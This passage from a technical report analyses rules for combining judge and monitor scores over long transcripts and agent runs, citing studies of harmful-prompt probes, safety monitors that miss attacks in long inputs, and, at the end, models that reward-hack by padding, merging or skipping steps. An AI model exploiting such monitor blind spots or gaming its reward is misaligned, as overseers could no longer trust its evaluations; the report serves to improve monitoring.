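| Hard maximum, on a probe built for rolling means | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% |

An attention-weighted mean gives each token a weight as well as a score, so a suspicious passage can count for more than the text around it. The weights must add up to one, however, so enough ordinary text can still outweigh the passage. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. They have 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a prompt of 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, although they describe its problem on long prompts as triggering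 too often.

The maximum of rolling means is the highest attention-weighted mean over any ten-token window of the prompt. A one-token window would give the plain maximum, and a window as long as the prompt would give a mean over the whole prompt.

The advantage of a short window is easiest to calculate when the window takes a plain average and token scores have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of a million harmless token scores is then about 4.9σ above their average. Averaging ten tokens divides the noise by √10, so the highest rolling mean is about 1.5σ above the average. A ten-token passage in which every score is 3σ too high therefore stands out in the rolling mean, but would usually be missed by the plain maximum. A single stray token at 6σ would trigger the plain maximum, but raises its window's mean by only 0.6σ. The window stays the same size however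 long the prompt is, so extra text doesn't dilute a harmful passage.

A language-model judge weighs everything in a chunk together, which has much the same effect as averaging neighbouring scores. The maximum or "any" rule then picks out the worst chunk. Averaging neighbouring chunks as well would make sense only if real faults usually ran across several of them.

The rule explains only part of the difference between the probes. Four probes that used a hard maximum had false-alarm rates of 1.9%, 7.8%, 44% and 82% on long harmless prompts, so the scores mattered at least as much as the rule. Training an attention probe on long prompts fixed its misses without changing the rule, but the training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues chose the maximum of rolling means for further experiments, although two other probes trained only on short prompts had slightly lower overall error. The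 differences among the three were not statistically significant.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared the maximum and the mean for detecting factual errors in a model's answers. Its detector computes 256 features for each token, takes either the maximum or the mean of each feature over the whole answer, and gives one score. It therefore pools features instead of verdicts. The table shows AUC, the percentage chance that an answer with an error scores higher than one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

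| Model that wrote the answers | Average length, in tokens | Maximum | Mean | Lead of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 922 | 84.9 | 72.8 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 983 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 391 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 1.0 |

The maximum's lead grew with length for the two models whose answers became about four times as long, but shrank slightly for the one whose answers only doubled. This fits the theory that averaging dilutes a local error, but the evidence comes from only three models. The longer answers also came from different prompts and contained errors at different rates, so Fujikawa and Sato don't attribute the change to length alone. At the longer setting, the detectors for the 12B and 70B models were trained on only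 69 and 35 faulty answers, respectively.

Taking the maximum makes sense only if a high value indicates a fault. The maximum did best only when the detector had first computed useful features. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the model's raw internal states instead, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve tests on short answers.

### Why a high AUC can hide a poor verdict

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they fall on the right side of a threshold. Suppose a detector gives harmless short prompts 0.2 and harmful ones 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. On long prompts, dilution lowers these scores to 0.05 and 0.30. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 100 at both lengths, but the detector misses every harmful long prompt.

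Something like this may have happened to the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues chose all the thresholds on short prompts and penalized false alarms on ordinary requests much more heavily than missed attacks. The probe's long-prompt results therefore show that its scores were too low for its threshold, but not whether they could still separate attacks from harmless prompts.

AUC also gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including those too high for anyone to accept. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) addresses probes that raised false alarms when harmless conversations contained a few technical terms. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring window of 16 tokens. The new probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming phrase has less influence. Its training also discourages isolated high scores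 in harmless conversations.

The new method raised AUC by only about 0.8 points, closing 31% of the gap between the earlier method's 97.4 and a perfect 100. But the improvement was large at a usable threshold. When 1% of harmless conversations were allowed to trigger an alarm, the detection rate rose by 35.55%.

Combining chunks with the any-failure rule makes this problem worse because the false-alarm rate on each chunk must be extremely low. Keeping false fails to 5% of 100-chunk transcripts requires a rate of about 0.05% per chunk. False-alarm rates below 0.05% contribute at most 0.05 points out of 100 to the AUC. Two judges could therefore have almost identical AUCs even if, at that false-alarm rate, one catches nearly every bad chunk and the other catches none.

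Averaging several high-scoring windows doesn't help when false alarms share a cause. The probe that He and colleagues built still did worse on long, harmless conversations between experts, where technical terms appear throughout. Eight windows can all score high for the same harmless reason, just as a judge can make the same mistake about one project in all eight chunks.

### How large should a chunk be?

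Developers can change the number of chunks. Scout, for example, lets users change the chunk size by overriding the context window it detects. Suppose a transcript can be split into 100 small chunks or 10 large ones, and the judge raises independent false alarms on 1% of clean chunks of either size. The any-failure rule would wrongly fail 63% of clean transcripts split into small chunks and 10% of those split into large ones.

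However, larger chunks may make faults harder for the judge to find. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters either single sentences or long numbered lists of sentences, and asked which were toxic. With single sentences, Llama-3-8B found 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. Since about 11% of the sentences were toxic, it must have flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If errors were that frequent and independent, the any-failure rule would fail 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts.

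In the long lists, the share of sentences the model flagged was much closer to the true share. But the model found fewer of the toxic sentences, and it missed more of them as Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences. They assembled the lists from unrelated sentences, and the models are old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

Stronger judges still miss more when the input is long. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts of coding agents. The judges missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

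The size of this effect depends on the judge. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven judges were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini models read each long prompt whole, so there were no chunk verdicts to combine. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless long prompts, so chunking was hardly necessary for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, compared with 11% of short ones.

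Whether larger chunks are worth a higher miss rate depends mainly on how often the judge raises false alarms. The table assumes that a bad transcript has one faulty chunk, and that the judge misses the fault 10% of the time when chunks are small. It shows the highest miss rate at which large chunks still separate bad transcripts from good ones as well as small chunks do. Separation here means the failure rate of bad transcripts minus that of good ones.

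| False alarms per clean chunk | False fails, 100 small chunks | False fails, 10 large chunks | Highest miss rate at which large chunks are still as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 18% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, large chunks are better even if the judge misses six times as many faults, but with a rate of 0.1%, they are no longer better if the miss rate doubles. A developer who considers a missed fault much worse than a false alarm should accept a smaller increase in misses than the table allows.

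These figures assume that a large chunk is no more likely to cause a false alarm than a small one. That is reasonable if false alarms come from random slips in a call or from missing context. But if they come from ambiguous passages, a chunk ten times as long contains about ten times as many. A false-alarm rate of 1% on small chunks then becomes 9.6% on large ones, and the false-fail rate for the whole transcript is 63% either way. Larger chunks would then cause more misses without lowering the false-fail rate. They could even make false alarms more common, since the judges tested in *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones once transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens.

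The number of chunks also affects comparisons between agents. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments run by language models, divides each run into chunks of roughly equal length and counts the run as corrupt if the judge flags any of them. The paper uses this rule instead of reporting the share of chunks flagged, because that share depends on how long the chunks are and where the boundaries fall. For example, one flagged chunk is 10% of a run cut into ten chunks but 1% of the same run cut into 100. Under the any-chunk rule, though, longer runs are still more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, it would count 18% of clean 20-chunk runs as corrupt and 33% of clean 40-chunk runs, so a system of government could appear more corrupt just because it produced longer discussions.

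The combining rule can also change which chunk size seems best. *MedSNIP* compared single claims with groups of claims under several rules, in 14 combinations of dataset, judge and other settings. Groups were clearly better in 12 of the 14 when it took at least two false parts to fail an answer, but in only 7 under the any-failure rule. When an answer failed only if every part was false, single claims did better on one dataset. That reversal is weak evidence, because the F1 gap was 0.015 and checking identical text twice produced a difference of 0.013.

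Developers can measure the trade-off for their own judge by running it at two chunk sizes on the same set of transcripts, some clean and some with a known fault. If a much smaller share of the clean transcripts fail with larger chunks, most false alarms come from the number of calls or from missing context. If the share stays about the same, they come from the content, and cutting the transcript differently won't remove them.

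## Can a better rule or threshold keep both error rates down?

With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, the any-failure rule rejects most good 200-step trajectories, while the mean rule passes most 200-step trajectories that contain one bad step. Another formula can do better than either in some cases, but when the distributions of the judge's scores are known, no rule can do better than the likelihood ratio.

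### The best possible rule

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a set of scores from a bad trajectory, divided by the probability of getting them from a good one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, failing the trajectories with the highest ratios gives the lowest possible false-pass rate for any chosen false-fail rate.

Each step also has a ratio of its own, rᵢ, which is the probability of its score for a bad step divided by the probability for a good step. If the judge's errors are independent, the ratio for the whole trajectory depends on the kind of failure:

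- Every step is faulty: r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- One step is bad and could equally be any of them: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If step i is the bad one, the other steps' scores are equally probable under both explanations, so their probabilities cancel and leave rᵢ. The second formula averages rᵢ over all n steps because any of them could be the bad one.

The first formula removes the product rule's drift by multiplying ratios instead of scores. A score of 0.98 always lowers a product of scores. But if good steps get 0.98 more often than bad steps do, the ratio is below 1, so the step counts as evidence that the trajectory is good.

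Suppose again that good steps score 0.9 on average, with Gaussian noise of 0.1, and that a diffuse failure lowers every score by 0.03. The product of the likelihood ratios then depends only on the mean score and the length, so the mean is the best possible rule. If good and bad trajectories are equally common and both errors matter equally, the best threshold is 0.885 at every length.

Now suppose that one step is bad and scores 0.2 on average. A score of 0.2 has a ratio of about 44 billion, while a score of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.03, so the lowest score almost completely determines the average ratio. The best rule is therefore nearly identical to the minimum, with a threshold that falls from about 0.52 at 10 steps to 0.47 at 200.

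The simple rules are already close to the limit when noise is this well behaved, but even the best possible rule does poorly when the judge makes gross mistakes. If the judge scores 1% of good steps like bad ones, a score of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of only about 100. Averaging over 200 steps reduces that to 0.5, which is below 1, so one such score isn't evidence that the trajectory is bad.

### When the kind of failure is unknown

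A developer rarely knows how many steps will be bad. If each step is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the overall likelihood ratio is the product of the terms (1 − ε + ε × rᵢ), where rᵢ is how many times more likely step i's score is if the step is bad than if it is good. With ε = 5%, an ordinary step can lower the product by at most 5%, while a very bad step can multiply it many times over, so the formula responds to one very bad step as well as to many slightly bad ones. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* uses this model and warns that the test may fail if the assumed share of bad values, or the assumed size of their shift, is wrong.

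Wrong steps also tend to cluster, as they did in the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, analysed faults that cover an unbroken stretch of unknown position and length. A test can compute a likelihood ratio for every possible stretch, then use either the largest or the average. The largest is best only for the shortest faults, because there are many more separate short stretches than long ones, and chance extremes among them raise the threshold for stretches of every length. The average is best for long faults and only slightly worse than the largest for short ones.

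Subtracting an allowance that depends on the length of the stretch fixes the problem with using the largest value. For a stretch of ℓ steps out of n, Chan and Walther's allowance is √(2 ln(en/ℓ)) standard deviations. In a 200-step run, that is 3.5 for a single step and 2.2 for a stretch of 50. A run can then fail because the judge scores 50 consecutive steps slightly low, even if no single step scores very low.

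Averaging ratios also works when errors are linked. The ratio for a good step averages exactly 1, so the mean of n such ratios also averages 1, however closely the errors are related. A number that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. Failing a trajectory when its mean ratio reaches 20 keeps false fails to at most 5% at any length, provided the step ratios are right. Statisticians call such ratios e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recommends the mean, possibly weighted, for e-values with arbitrary dependence. It lists the product as an option for independent e-values but notes its large variance.

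In a 200-step run, a mean of 20 requires one step with a ratio of about 4,000. With Gaussian noise, a bad step reaches that ratio about 99% of the time. With a yes/no judge, if a = 1% and b = 30%, a flag has a ratio of only 70, so one flag is not enough.

### The same choice among p-values

Statisticians have combined the results of separate tests since at least the 1930s, using methods that correspond closely to the rules for step scores. A step's p-value is the share of good steps that would score at least as low. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values, like the product rule. Tippett's takes the smallest, like the minimum, and Edgington's adds them, like the mean. Unlike the step-score rules, each method corrects for the number of tests.

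Fisher's method, for example, compares −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) with its distribution when every step is good. For 200 good steps, this total averages 400 with a standard deviation of 28. If one step scores so low that only 1 in 100,000 good steps would match it, it adds about 21 more than an average step does, which is less than one standard deviation and easy to miss. *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (2024) gives Tippett's combined p-value as 1 − (1 − smallest p)ⁿ, which is 0.2% here and strong evidence of a fault. Fisher's method is better at detecting a small drop across all steps than a single very low score. If every step in the earlier example scores 0.03 too low, its total rises by about four standard deviations.

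Edgington's method has the same weakness as the mean. With two tests, p-values of 0 and 1 combine to 0.5, so a perfect step completely hides an impossible one.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, worked out which distribution of p-values makes each method the best possible test. Fisher's method is best when all the p-values follow a distribution that rises steeply near zero, and Edgington's is best when they follow one that falls off exponentially. Tippett's is exactly optimal only when the smallest p-value is surprisingly small and the others are spread evenly between it and 1. They call Tippett's method "very difficult to justify in practice" because that pattern is contrived.

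The objection to Tippett's method, which uses the smallest p-value, matters less for single-step failures than it seems. The simulations behind it drew every test from the alternative distribution, so they modeled failures spread across all steps, which the smallest p-value detects poorly. When one step is clearly bad, the exactly optimal rule averages the steps' likelihood ratios, and Tippett's method comes very close to it.

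### Weighing yes-or-no judgments

Many judges only flag a step or clear it. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine such answers from several detectors of the same event. In this report's notation, a flag adds ln((1 − b)/a) to the evidence of a fault, and a clearance adds ln(b/(1 − a)), which is negative for any useful detector. Each detector has its own a and b, so a flag from a detector with few false alarms counts for more.

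For example, an automated test and a language-model judge might both check the same step:

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by | A clearance multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 0.50 |
| Language-model judge | 5% | 20% | 16 | 0.21 |

Suppose that 1 step in 100 is bad. A step flagged only by the test then has about a 52% chance of being bad, a step flagged only by the judge has about a 7% chance, and a step flagged by both has a 99% chance. An any-failure rule rejects the step in all three cases, while a rule that requires both flags accepts it in the first two, even though the chance that it is bad is much higher in the first.

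The formula is optimal only for the yes-or-no answers it receives, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning a score into a yes or no discards information. The formula also requires the detectors' errors to be independent once the true state is known. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to correlated answers, but the extended formula needs the correlations among every pair, triple and larger group of detectors. For ten detectors, that means 1,013 correlations for good steps and another 1,013 for bad ones.

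### Counting flags

If one judge checks every step with the same a and b, every flag has the same weight, so only the number of flags matters. This is the counting rule, which *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) derives from the optimal rule in this way for sensors that perform equally well. Any-failure is the counting rule with a threshold of one flag.

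Requiring more flags to fail a trajectory reduces false fails, but the number needed rises with length. With a = 1%, the number of false alarms in a good 200-step trajectory follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2. Five or more occur 5.2% of the time and six or more 1.6% of the time, so keeping false fails under 5% requires six flags. The same limit requires two flags at 10 steps and three at 50.

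A threshold of six flags works well for failures spread over many steps. If 20 of the 200 steps are bad and the judge misses 30% of them, it flags about 14 on average, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 such trajectories passes. The rule catches 96% of trajectories with ten bad steps and 47% of those with five. It catches only 4% of those with one bad step, because reaching six flags then takes at least five false alarms.

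The next table compares several thresholds for a trajectory with one bad step in 200. The last row uses a second check of each flag, which the next part explains.

| Fail the trajectory if there is at least | Good trajectories that fail | Bad trajectories that fail | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 87% | 96% | 9 |
| Two flags | 60% | 78% | 19 |
| Three flags | 32% | 51% | 19 |
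| Six flags | 1.6% | 4% | 2 |
| One flag confirmed by a second check | 2% | 50% | 48 |

No other threshold for the number of flags gives a difference above 19 points. When every flag has the same weight, only the count matters, so no other way of combining these flags does better either. A single flag in 200 steps is weak evidence that the trajectory is good, because good trajectories get two on average. If half of all trajectories are bad, a trajectory with exactly one flag has a 39% chance of being bad.

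When the judge gives numerical scores, higher criticism extends the counting rule by trying many cutoffs. For each cutoff, it measures how far the number of lower-scoring steps exceeds the number expected if all steps were good, in standard deviations, and it keeps the largest excess. For example, if 1% of good steps score below a cutoff and 8 of 200 steps do, the excess is 6 steps, or 4.3 standard deviations. The threshold for the final verdict has to allow for the number of cutoffs tried.

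Higher criticism's theoretical advantages may not carry over to trajectories of ordinary length. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that even a million values were too few for the theory to explain his simulation results. There, an average of likelihood ratios did about as well as the better of higher criticism and a rival test, whether the shifted values were rare or fairly common. A developer with 200-step runs would do better to simulate the candidate rules than to rely on the theory.

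### Checking each flag again

New information helps more than a better count. Suppose a second judge examines every flagged step, and the flag stands only if the second judge agrees. If both judges have a = 1% and b = 30% and their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

- False alarms: 1% × 1% = 0.01% per step
- Misses: 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad steps

Applying the any-failure rule to the confirmed flags cuts false fails in 200-step trajectories from 87% to about 2%, but the judges then miss a single bad step 51% of the time instead of 30%. When a trajectory has five bad steps, the rule still catches it 97% of the time, about twice as often as the six-flag rule.

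The second check covers only flagged steps. A good 200-step trajectory has about two, so a developer can use a much more expensive model for them, or a person. A second check can also reduce misses, because the first judge can flag steps more readily if the second is strict about confirming them. If the first has a = 5% and b = 10%, and the second has a = 0.5% and b = 20%, the pair wrongly fails about 5% of good 200-step trajectories and misses 28% of single bad steps. The second judge then has about ten flags to check in each good trajectory instead of two.

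A second check helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and repeated calls have the same limit. The second check should therefore use something the first did not, such as a test or the missing part of the transcript.

### Thresholds that adjust for length

Another way to control false fails is to require stronger evidence to flag each step as trajectories get longer. To keep the false-fail rate at F over n steps, the Bonferroni correction allows each step a false-alarm rate of F/n. The Šidák correction allows 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), the formula used earlier for the rate a judge must achieve. For F = 5% and 200 steps, they allow 0.025% and 0.0256%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

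Šidák's and Bonferroni's formulas differ more in their assumptions than in their results. Šidák's is exact when errors are independent, while Bonferroni's holds however the errors are linked, because the chance that at least one event occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. *TextSeal* (2026), a method for finding watermarked passages in long documents, relies on Bonferroni's bound when it searches many windows of text. If it looks for several separate passages at once, it also counts every way of choosing them. Similarly, a rule that searches 200 steps for any suspicious pair makes 19,900 comparisons.

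With Gaussian noise, lowering the threshold as the number of steps grows lets through almost no additional bad steps. The threshold that keeps false fails at 5% drops from 0.64 at 10 steps to 0.59 at 50 and 0.55 at 200. A bad step that scores 0.2 on average is still far below it.

No adjustment fixes the judge's gross mistakes, though. If 1% of good steps get a score of about 0.2, the threshold has to drop almost to zero, where it catches only about one in forty real errors. Very low false-alarm rates also require finely graded scores, and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 may have no score that only 0.025% of good steps receive.

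### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Both corrections require the error rate per step, which is hard to measure when it is so low. Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids this problem. A developer collects good trajectories, records the lowest step score in each, and sets the threshold so that few of these minimum scores fall below it. With 99 good trajectories and a 5% target, the threshold is the fifth-lowest minimum score. A new good trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of falling below it.

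This is still the any-failure rule, but the adjustment for length and for correlated errors within a trajectory comes from the data. If false alarms cluster in a few good trajectories, the worst scores of the other good trajectories stay high, so the threshold can be higher than Bonferroni's.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared Bonferroni thresholds with calibration on the worst score, using a diffusion model that made each image by removing noise in 18 steps. The detector had to flag runs that would end in a copy of a training image. With a false-alarm target of 5%, Bonferroni thresholds gave actual rates of about 2% for both kinds of score tested, while calibration on the worst score gave 4.4% and 5.0%. Both approaches caught over 99% of the copies, but calibration on the worst score raised the alarm earlier, and the difference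 was clear for one kind of score.

The approaches also need very different amounts of data. With T steps and a target error rate of F, setting a separate Bonferroni threshold for each step takes at least T/F − 1 good runs, while calibrating the worst score takes at least 1/F − 1. For 18 steps and a 5% target, that is 359 runs versus 19. For 200 steps, the separate thresholds would take 3,999 runs, while calibrating the worst score would still take 19.

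*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to stop a language model partway through a bad answer. It sets one threshold for all steps and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below it. The method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms if the threshold is calibrated on bad trajectories. It can keep both error rates low only if the scores separate good and bad trajectories well enough, and in the paper, keeping missed failures low produced many false alarms.

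How many wrong answers the monitors caught depended heavily on the quality of the scores. On a weak model's mathematics solutions, with a false-alarm target near 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong answers when they used a PRM, but about 50% when they used the solving model's own confidence in each word.

### E-valuator

A calibrated threshold on the worst score uses each score separately, whereas *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) learns how to combine all the scores so far. The method works with any judge that scores a trajectory after each step, and it needs only a label for whether each calibration run ended in a correct answer.

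The method guarantees that the chance of ever flagging a successful trajectory, across all its steps, is at most α, even though the length of the run isn't known in advance.

After each step t, the method estimates a density ratio, Mₜ. This is the probability of the scores so far in an unsuccessful run, divided by their probability in a successful one, so it is a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence. Nobody knows these probabilities, but Bayes' rule turns the ratio into something a simple classifier can learn:

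Mₜ = [P(failure | scores so far) / P(success | scores so far)] × [P(success) / P(failure)]

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after step 5 the classifier gives this one a 20% chance. The ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. The team trains a separate logistic regression for each step number, using all the scores up to that step, so it can learn to give little weight to a dip at step 2 and much more to a steady decline. In effect, this learns the combining rule from the data, without requiring the scores to be independent.

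If the ratio were exact, a fixed threshold of 1/α would keep the false-fail rate at or below α for runs of any length. In a successful run, the expected value of the next ratio would equal the current one. By Ville's inequality, such a ratio, starting at 1, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a threshold of 20 would limit false fails to 5%.

A learned ratio is only approximate, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a separate half of the calibration data:

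1. Take the n successful trajectories and find the highest ratio that each one reaches.
2. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability no more than δ.
4. Use the k-th value as the threshold, and flag any new run whose ratio exceeds it.

δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky calibration sample produces a threshold that flags too readily. With 200 successful trajectories and α and δ both at 5%, k is 196, so only four of the 200 exceed the threshold. If the 5% limit only had to hold on average over calibration samples, nine could exceed it. The stronger guarantee makes flagging more cautious and requires more data. With fewer than 59 successful trajectories at these settings, the threshold is infinite and the method never flags anything.

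The overall false-alarm rate is at most α + δ. In the experiments, δ was a tenth of each target rate and α was the rest. With a 5% target, setting the threshold requires at least 116 successful trajectories.

### What the learned ratio adds

One of the six tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. After each of the agent's tool calls, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the chance that the run would succeed. The table shows the results with a false-alarm target of 40%.

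| Method | Unsuccessful runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any raw score is below 0.4 | 84% | 60% | 24 |
| Calibrated threshold on the worst score | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% | 43 |
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% | 47 |

The first two rows have the same difference. Calibrating the threshold brought false alarms within the target, but here it only traded one error for the other. The learned ratio reduced both errors, and calibration then kept its false alarms within the target. The calibrated threshold on raw scores was also far more conservative than necessary, at 12% instead of 40%. Perhaps the judge used only a few round numbers, so many runs shared the same worst score.

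A 31% false-alarm rate would still be too high for most purposes. The judge was weak, with an AUC of 65 on this test, and a guarantee on false alarms doesn't make its scores more informative. E-valuator also flagged failing runs sooner, after an average of 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated threshold on raw scores. On one mathematics test, stopping flagged runs early preserved 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

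Schirmer and colleagues' results are less favourable to the learned ratio. On mathematics, their single calibrated threshold performed about as well as E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. E-valuator caught the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, but the single threshold caught the most on another set of harmful exchanges.

The difference probably comes from the judges. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer mathematics PRM from Qwen, while Sadhuka and colleagues used one from Math-Shepherd. When low scores already identify most failures, a learned combination has little to add. The speed comparison is also not quite fair because it averages only over the failures each method caught, so a method that catches more of the difficult cases may look slower.

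### Why calibrated scores are not enough

Judge scores are calibrated if, of all the steps scored 0.3, 30% belong to trajectories that succeed. The false-fail rate is the share of successful trajectories that a rule fails. If a rule fails every trajectory whose calibrated score drops below 0.05, this rate can still exceed 5%, because calibration only concerns how often low-scoring trajectories succeed.

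Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme example with a single score per run. The score is 0.005 for 99% of runs and 0.5 for the other 1%, and both values are perfectly calibrated. A user who wants 1% false alarms flags every score of 0.01 or less. But about half of all successful runs scored 0.005, so the real false-alarm rate is about 50%.

Repeated scoring makes this worse, because a successful run can start doubtfully or dip in the middle. Suppose that each score is the true chance of success given everything so far, and that a share v₀ of runs succeed. If the rule fails any run whose score drops to λ, the same argument that gives Ville's inequality limits false fails to

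λ(1 − v₀) / ((1 − λ)v₀)

The actual rate comes close to this limit when scores change gradually. At a threshold of 0.4, the limit is 67% if half of all runs succeed and 7% if 90% succeed. For a target of 5%, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.31 when 90% of runs succeed, 0.05 when half succeed, and 0.012 when 20% succeed.

The limit doesn't depend on length, so ideal scores would solve the length problem. But each score has to be correct given the whole history, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary calibration. In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, recalibrating each score to match the observed success rate did not keep false alarms within the target.

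### When lengths or tasks change

Every calibration guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same population as the calibration set. A calibrated threshold's guarantee covers only good runs, so a change in the success rate alone doesn't break it, but a change in what good runs look like can.

A change in run length is the clearest case where a calibrated threshold can stop controlling false fails. Suppose half of the good runs in a calibration set have 20 steps and half have 200, and a single threshold keeps false fails to 5% overall. If errors are independent across steps, the threshold fails about 1% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones. If the agent later gets only 200-step tasks, the false-fail rate rises to 9%, and at 1,000 steps it would be 38%. E-valuator has a similar weakness because it has no classifier for steps beyond the longest runs it learned from, so it reuses the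 last one.

Harder tasks have the same effect even when length doesn't change. In the ProcessBench results, a single threshold gave much higher false-fail rates on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. An overall rate of 5% can also include a much higher rate on one type of task from the start.

When a judge reviews finished runs, a developer can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths and each type of task. At a 5% target, each of these groups needs at least 19 good runs, or 59 for the stronger guarantee with δ at 5%. Live monitoring is harder because the final length isn't known yet.

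Regular checks on new good runs can show whether the calibration still holds. If the true false-fail rate is 5%, more than 10 of 100 good runs would fail only about 1% of the time, so that result is a reason to recalibrate.

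## What happens when a model is trained on the combined score?

A flaw in a combining rule does limited damage when the rule only grades finished trajectories. It matters more when developers train a model to raise the score, because exploiting the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking, may be easier than doing the task better.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, the judge scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes attempts that scored above average more likely. Developers can also use a combining rule to train the judge when they have labels for whole trajectories but not for steps.

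### How a model can game each rule

Suppose a model writes a five-step solution, and the judge scores four steps 0.90 and one difficult step 0.20. The table shows how several changes would affect the combined score if the other steps' scores stayed the same.

| Change to the solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Correct the bad step, so it scores 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
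| Add ten trivial steps that score 0.99 | 13.70 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Merge the four good steps into one at 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Leave out the difficult step | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Padding the solution raises the sum and the mean more than correcting it does. Padding also raises the geometric mean, from 0.67 to 0.87. Merging steps raises the product slightly, and leaving out the difficult step gives a higher product than getting it right. The minimum doesn't reward padding or merging, but it gives the same score for avoiding the difficult step as for correcting it. A model trained on the minimum can therefore score well with safe steps that never solve the problem.

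Models have learned several of these tricks. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could get a very high total reward from a PRM by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies caps high step rewards, and another replaces each reward with the difference between the rewards of neighbouring steps. The intermediate terms cancel when these differences are summed, so extra steps can't keep raising the total.

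Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report in *ScalePRM* that a model padded its solutions when its reward included a mean of step judgments. The reward gave 60% weight to the judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps the judge marked correct. The model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later.

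If one step is wrong, splitting 19 steps into 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But the training algorithm, GRPO, divides the differences in reward between attempts at the same problem by the standard deviation of those rewards. When all the attempts get the same overall verdict, even a difference of 0.01 can determine which attempts the model learns from.

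Another reward in the *ScalePRM* experiments divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The product rule should also favour merged steps, but this experiment used a different formula, so it is only indirect evidence of that.

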